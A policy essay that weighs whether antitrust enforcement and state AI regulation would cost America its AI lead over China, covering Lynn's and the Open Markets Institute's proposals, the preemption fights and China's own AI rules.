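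Pressure can still work. In March 2025, amid tariff threats, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, and AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Needs Reassurances on Semiconductor Reshoring* (2025) concluded that the tactics appeared to have had some effect. ITIF's *Trump's Proposed Tariffs on Taiwanese Semiconductors Would Backfire* (2025) had argued two months earlier that Washington didn't need tariffs because it had already brought Taiwanese chipmaking to America without them. Persuasion may have brought the first factories and threats the later ones. Either way, making chips in Arizona reduces America's exposure to an earthquake or invasion in Taiwan, but TSMC keeps its near-monopoly.

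Lynn admitted that the plan would be hard to sell abroad, but thought most key allies would come to see that it served everyone's security. Taiwan has the most to lose, and Sacks, in *Trump Trade Policy Feeds Taiwan Growing US Skepticism*, describes worry there about how moving supply chains would affect the island's safety. Spreading the factories around would make an invasion less disastrous for everyone else. But if the world's need for Taiwanese chips helps to deter an invasion, spreading them around could also make one more likely, a risk Lynn did not weigh.

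Few critics, if any, seem to have addressed Lynn's quota specifically. An essay in The Liberal Patriot comes close. It cites Lynn with approval, but argues that advocates of cutting economic ties with China overlook that sudden trade barriers do widespread damage because a few companies and suppliers control so many supply chains. This is awkward for Lynn, since the more fragile he shows the system to be, the more slowly the government has to change it. He could meet the objection by raising the tariffs only as new factories open, which would keep the quota but give up the six-month schedule.

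### Big Tech's ties to China

Sitaraman (2020), Lynn's ally at Vanderbilt, applied the worry about dependence to Big Tech itself in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*. He pointed out that Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Amazon ran one of China's largest cloud services. Because Chinese doctrine requires companies to share technology with the military, he thought American companies working there were probably helping the Chinese military, knowingly or not. Their business in China also gave Beijing leverage, since a company afraid of losing Chinese customers might censor what Americans see or lobby Washington for policies that suit China.

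Some of this is now out of date. A few years later, Laskai and Foster noted that American technology companies had soured on China as it turned inward, and that Meta had gone from courting China's leaders to attacking the country's censorship. Apple remained entrenched in China.

Sitaraman's case for breaking up companies because of their ties with China depends on showing that many small companies would be harder to pressure than a few large ones. He argues that some of the small companies would find other suppliers or ignore the Chinese market, and that their differing interests would stop them from lobbying as a bloc. He considers the objection that monopoly profits might let a giant refuse China's terms while thin margins push small companies to accept them, but rejects it because the actual giants were "desperate to integrate further".

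That shows how large companies behave, but not what smaller ones would do in their place. Google's history even partly supports the rejected theory. In 2010 the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results and gave up most of that market, which would have been much harder for a company without large profits elsewhere. Sitaraman is more convincing on lobbying, since companies with different businesses often want different things from Washington, as Nvidia and Anthropic do on chip exports.

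He also feared that the Pentagon would become as dependent on a few technology companies as it already was on a few arms makers. He cited a 2019 government audit of 183 major weapons contracts, which found that 67% had involved no competition. Matt Stoller made a similar case in a speech published by ProMarket, in which he argued against Robert Atkinson by name. Stoller said the American military had only one domestic source for many of its supplies, from flares to high-voltage cable, so China need only gain control of that one producer. These are good reasons to worry about arms makers, but the claim that the Pentagon would become as dependent on cloud companies was a prediction.

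### What large companies contribute

Both sides cite the Pentagon's attempt to buy a worldwide cloud service, known as JEDI. Bateman wrote in 2019 that only Amazon and Microsoft were eligible, because only companies of their size could pay for hardened data centres around the world and the undersea cables between them. Laskai and Foster cite the contest as a warning, because it left the Pentagon with two choices for an essential system. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and divided its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so more than two companies could do the work, though none of the four is small.

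Bateman's other main example was intelligence. American law compels companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents, and the most popular services attract users from all over the world, some of them hostile. He feared that after a break-up the smaller successors would lose users to Chinese companies, which can ignore American law, and that each would see only a small part of what its users did. Each successor would likely see less, but it is less certain that they would lose users to Chinese companies, because an independent Instagram would still be American and its users would have no obvious reason to leave.

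Large companies can also respond to attacks on a larger scale than small ones can. When Russian hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds software, which thousands of companies and government offices used to manage their networks, Microsoft sent out an update that made Windows computers quarantine it. Laskai and Foster credit the update with preventing some of the worst damage. But they also note that in the early 2000s, viruses that exploited Windows disabled large numbers of American computers at once. Nearly everyone used Windows, which is why both its flaws and Microsoft's fixes affected so many computers.

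Bateman wanted federal authorities to stay in charge of the cases and wanted any remedy to protect national security, but he did not ask for immunity. The break-up of AT&T in the 1980s is a precedent. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, fought it because the Pentagon relied on AT&T's network for military command. Judge Harold Greene gave the Pentagon a hearing, and the break-up went ahead under a plan that included a control centre from which the separate networks could operate together in an emergency.

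Laskai and Foster favor competition, with narrow exemptions, such as for joint research. They suggest that Washington can do more with its own spending than by breaking up companies. After the Second World War, it ended Alcoa's monopoly by selling government-owned aluminium plants to new competitors. Decades later, contracts and technical help from NASA and the Pentagon allowed SpaceX to challenge the only large American supplier of military rocket launches. In both cases the government helped create a second supplier without first punishing customers for using the only one they had, which Lynn's plan for TSMC would have done.

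## Would regulating AI at home hand the lead to China?

The fourth premise of the race argument is that antitrust cases and regulation would weaken the companies America depends on. Since 2025, the argument's supporters have used this premise mostly against state AI laws, which they want the federal government to override, a step known as preemption. This dispute is the closest the race argument has come to being tested, because legislators had to vote.

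### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into a draft budget bill. The ban covered AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, and came with no federal rules to replace the state ones.

The Open Markets Institute's reply, *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs*, called the plan a "democracy-free decade" for the industry. Courtney Radsch, who directs the institute's journalism centre, called it "a corporate coup". The reply was about who gets to make the rules and never mentioned China, so it left the main argument for the ban unanswered.

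The House passed the bill with the ban in it, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to take it out. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn failed. By November Republicans were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

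President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers a privacy group that has objected to each federal move since the order, arguing that only Congress can override the states. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. By late November 2026, none of these measures had become a statute.

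After the Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement in May 2026, before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis probably needed little persuading, because he had been asking Congress to override the law since at least 2025.

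The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the ten-year ban. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, began with a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November Trahan called for making the bill a federal minimum, so that states could keep stricter rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to go on differing but thinks a federal standard is possible.

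### The case for one national rule

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued for preemption before a House subcommittee in September 2025. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, over 130 of them in New York. The bills defined even basic terms such as "high risk" differently. A company that sells nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state, so California could end up setting national rules. He said that allowing this just as the contest with China was getting under way would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot".

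Thierer wanted AI to remain subject to some laws. Under his plan, Congress would override state rules on the most advanced models and on audits for algorithmic bias, and a federal standards agency would oversee model safety. States would keep applying their ordinary laws on fraud and discrimination. He could also quote Democratic governors, including Polis, who disliked having fifty different sets of rules.

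In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a group of organisations asked Congress in January 2026 for temporary preemption. They argued that companies pass on to customers the cost of complying with many different laws, and that start-ups suffer most because large companies can absorb the expense. They warned of a disadvantage against "global competitors" but did not name China.

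The point about start-ups is awkward for both sides. If state laws mainly burden small companies, Lynn's institute may be helping the giants by defending those laws. But the race argument is that America needs its giants, and the letter's signatories expect the giants to cope, so the laws may not threaten the companies that matter most to that argument.

Neither Thierer nor the signatories estimated how much state laws would slow American AI. The count of 1,000 bills is little help in estimating this, since most bills never pass. Events since then suggest that mild laws do little harm. California's law on the most advanced models, which mainly makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, and the largest American companies still spent more on data centres that year than ever before. A stricter law might well do more harm. Colorado's original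 act would have been a useful test of this, but the state replaced it before it took effect.

Thierer objects that state laws conflict and that they are too strict, two problems that need different solutions. One strict federal law would end the conflict without making the rules less strict. Trahan's federal floor would leave some of the conflict, because California could still go further than Congress. Strictness matters more for the contest with China, since a single national rule can slow a developer down as much as fifty state rules can.

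### China's own rules

The race argument also depends on Chinese developers being freer than American ones, but they have been regulated for years. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment first. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a test of model safety. By August, officials had drawn up almost 200 technical standards for the industry, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (China Daily, 2026).

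On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that developers and operators will be expected to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, which overlaps with the FRONTIER Act. The agency also promised transition periods, guidance and "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under looser supervision.

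So far this is only a plan, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) had already described it in July. A good deal of Chinese regulation also protects the Communist Party from criticism rather than the public from dangerous AI, so its burden is hard to compare with that of an American safety law. But Chinese companies came within a few months of the American leaders while working under these rules. Over the past year, according to research that ifeng cites, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 17.1% of downloads worldwide and American ones for 15.8%. Downloads measure popularity more than ability, and Chinese companies give away more of their best models. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that regulation by itself loses the race.

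Thierer could reply that China has one national government making its rules, while in America fifty states can each make their own. That is a fair argument for a federal law, but it doesn't justify a weak one.

Washington and Beijing have also begun to discuss limits. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's version was that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither side has announced anything that obliges it to slow its own companies. If the talks produced limits that each country could check, an American rule would no longer necessarily give China an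 advantage, but Congress can't count on such limits yet.

### When companies and the state merge

Lynn's own objection to national champions is political. In his October 2024 interview with Hendrix, he compared the big platforms to King James I of England, who prided himself on his power to "make and unmake people". Lynn argued that Google or Amazon can ruin a business by cutting it off from its customers, because the law does not force them to treat everyone alike. A president who controls a few such companies has the same power over speech and trade without passing a law. Lynn imagined Trump taking over X, Facebook and Google to "make them work for me". He thought the executives might equally end up controlling the president, and that the public would be in danger either way.

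Lynn said a Trump victory would "almost inevitably" lead to this result. Two years after Trump won, the record is mixed. In Colorado, federal lawyers and Musk's company attacked the same state law. But the administration also continued antitrust cases against some of the largest companies, which is inconsistent with treating them as champions.

Under Lynn's argument, national champions are self-defeating if the purpose of the AI race is to keep a free country in the lead. Technology companies often imply this purpose when they describe China as a threat to American democracy, as Transformer recounts. A merger of the state and the platforms would defeat it even if American models were the best in the world.

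Lynn has shown that national champions are dangerous, but not that they make a country weaker, which is what matters if the aim is only national power. An obedient Google could be very useful to a government that wanted to watch its citizens or build weapons. To show that the merger would also weaken the country, Lynn would need evidence that favoured companies stop inventing. The evidence he offers is his untested history of American manufacturing and the example of Boeing.

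Lynn also moves quickly from the government favouring a company to the government merging with it. Sparing Google from an antitrust case gives its executives a reason to please whoever could revive the case, but it does not put an official in charge of the company. The pressure to please would be stronger if the exemption depended on a president's goodwill than if Congress had written it into law.

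Antitrust can give a president the same leverage, since he can threaten a break-up as easily as he can promise to prevent one. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, objects that antitrust should not serve political ends. The danger is real, because prosecutors have much more freedom to choose targets the president dislikes if they can go after a company for being too powerful, without showing that it raised prices or shut out competitors.

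Lynn himself gave an example when he told Hendrix, without offering evidence, that Trump had moved against Google in his first term partly because Rupert Murdoch wanted the company taken down. If that is true, the search case Lynn celebrates began partly as a political favour. A judge still found that Google had broken the law. The courts therefore offer some protection against a bad motive, as long as the law still requires proof of specific conduct. AIER's objection is strongest where neo-Brandeisians would loosen that requirement.

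Some conservatives share Lynn's fear but disagree with his remedy. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* calls a partnership between government and "Big AI" "the ultimate threat", but argues that safety rules would bring it about by entrenching one or two companies. That could happen if officials negotiated licences privately with a few developers, but it is less likely under a public rule that applies to everyone.

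The institute has been wary of such partnerships. In November 2026 the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) called a proposal for the government to take equity stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". A month earlier, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, had dismissed AI developers' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse". The companies sought the exemption for talks on safety and the pace of development, so this time they were justifying antitrust relief on grounds of caution rather than speed.

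### What Lynn and the institute would do instead

Lynn starts from common carrier rules, which make the owner of an essential network serve all customers on equal terms. His model is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which Congress wrote for railroads and extended to communications in 1910. He told Hendrix that under these rules everyone gets the same service at the same price, and a big corporation waits in line behind a small one that came first. The simplicity of the rules is also his best answer to AIER, because it leaves officials little room to favour some companies over others.

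Applied to cloud computing, the rule would mostly change who controls AI. If Google had to put its own researchers in the same queue for chips as Anthropic's, Google's next model might come later and Anthropic's sooner, but the country would have just as many chips. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes similar neutrality rules for AI models, so that a developer could not cut off an application that competes with its own. Lynn's allies Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust suits and could help companies that build on AI models. The drawback is that a company may invest less if it can't favour its own products.

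The Open Markets Institute would go further with the cloud, separating it from the largest platforms and regulating it as a utility. Of its structural proposals, this one seems the most likely to slow AI down. A separate cloud company could not draw on Google's search profits. Regulators could make up for some of that lost funding by guaranteeing a return on new data centres, and electric utilities with such guarantees have sometimes built too much. But a long fight over the separation would come first, and companies might delay building until they knew who would own the data centres.

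Thierer rejects the whole approach. He attributes America's lead in computing to Congress's decision in the 1990s not to treat the internet as a regulated utility. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* adds that the AI market looks full of new entrants, with OpenAI ahead among consumers and Anthropic among businesses. This is a stronger argument against utility rules for models than against those for the cloud.

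Divestiture forces a company to sell part of itself, and its effect on AI depends on which part. In 2024 Lynn welcomed the Justice Department's suggestion that Google might lose Chrome or Android, though the judge later declined to order either sale. In 2026 the Open Markets Institute's *Right of Way* called for "breaking up Waymo and Google Maps", Waymo being Google's robotaxi affiliate. Selling a browser or a map service would not take chips away from AI research, but it could reduce the profits that pay for them, and a robotaxi company might work less well without the maps. The institute also wants to undo Big Tech's stakes in AI developers. In 2023 that would have deprived OpenAI and Anthropic of money they needed, but it would hurt them less now that both can raise money elsewhere.

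Two of the institute's other proposals concern the data used to build models. It wants strict enforcement of copyright, which would make training data more expensive for American developers and might not bind Chinese ones, so the worry about China has some force here. It also considers data public when platforms collect it while providing essential services. Lynn told Hendrix that a court could "tomorrow" stop Google from using such data to manipulate people, but that opening it safely to researchers and other businesses would take years. A court order might slow some of Google's work, but opening the data would help Google's competitors.

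Public computing, in which the government owns data centres and lets universities and small companies use them, would speed up AI development if the government bought capacity that nobody else would have built. But while chips are scarce, the government would partly be bidding for them against the companies whose capacity it hoped to supplement.

The Open Markets Institute's newest work is about AI agents, programs that shop, book and send messages on a person's behalf. It published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* in November 2026, and Colville (2026) set out the report's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. A company that supplied most people's agents could charge merchants for access, steer purchases towards its partners and choose what news its users see. Google, Microsoft and Meta have an advantage because they can connect an agent to the email, calendars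 and browsers they already run. One company's dominance is still a forecast, since six companies have released such agents since mid-2026 and users can switch between them.

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises an earlier report by Sally Hubbard, which proposed that an AI agent doing a lawyer's or estate agent's work should owe its client the same legal duty as a human would. She also asked for audits and for rules that let competing agents work with the same services. Audits would take developers some time. The duty to the client would mostly cost them commissions and advertising revenue, and it would not make the model less capable.
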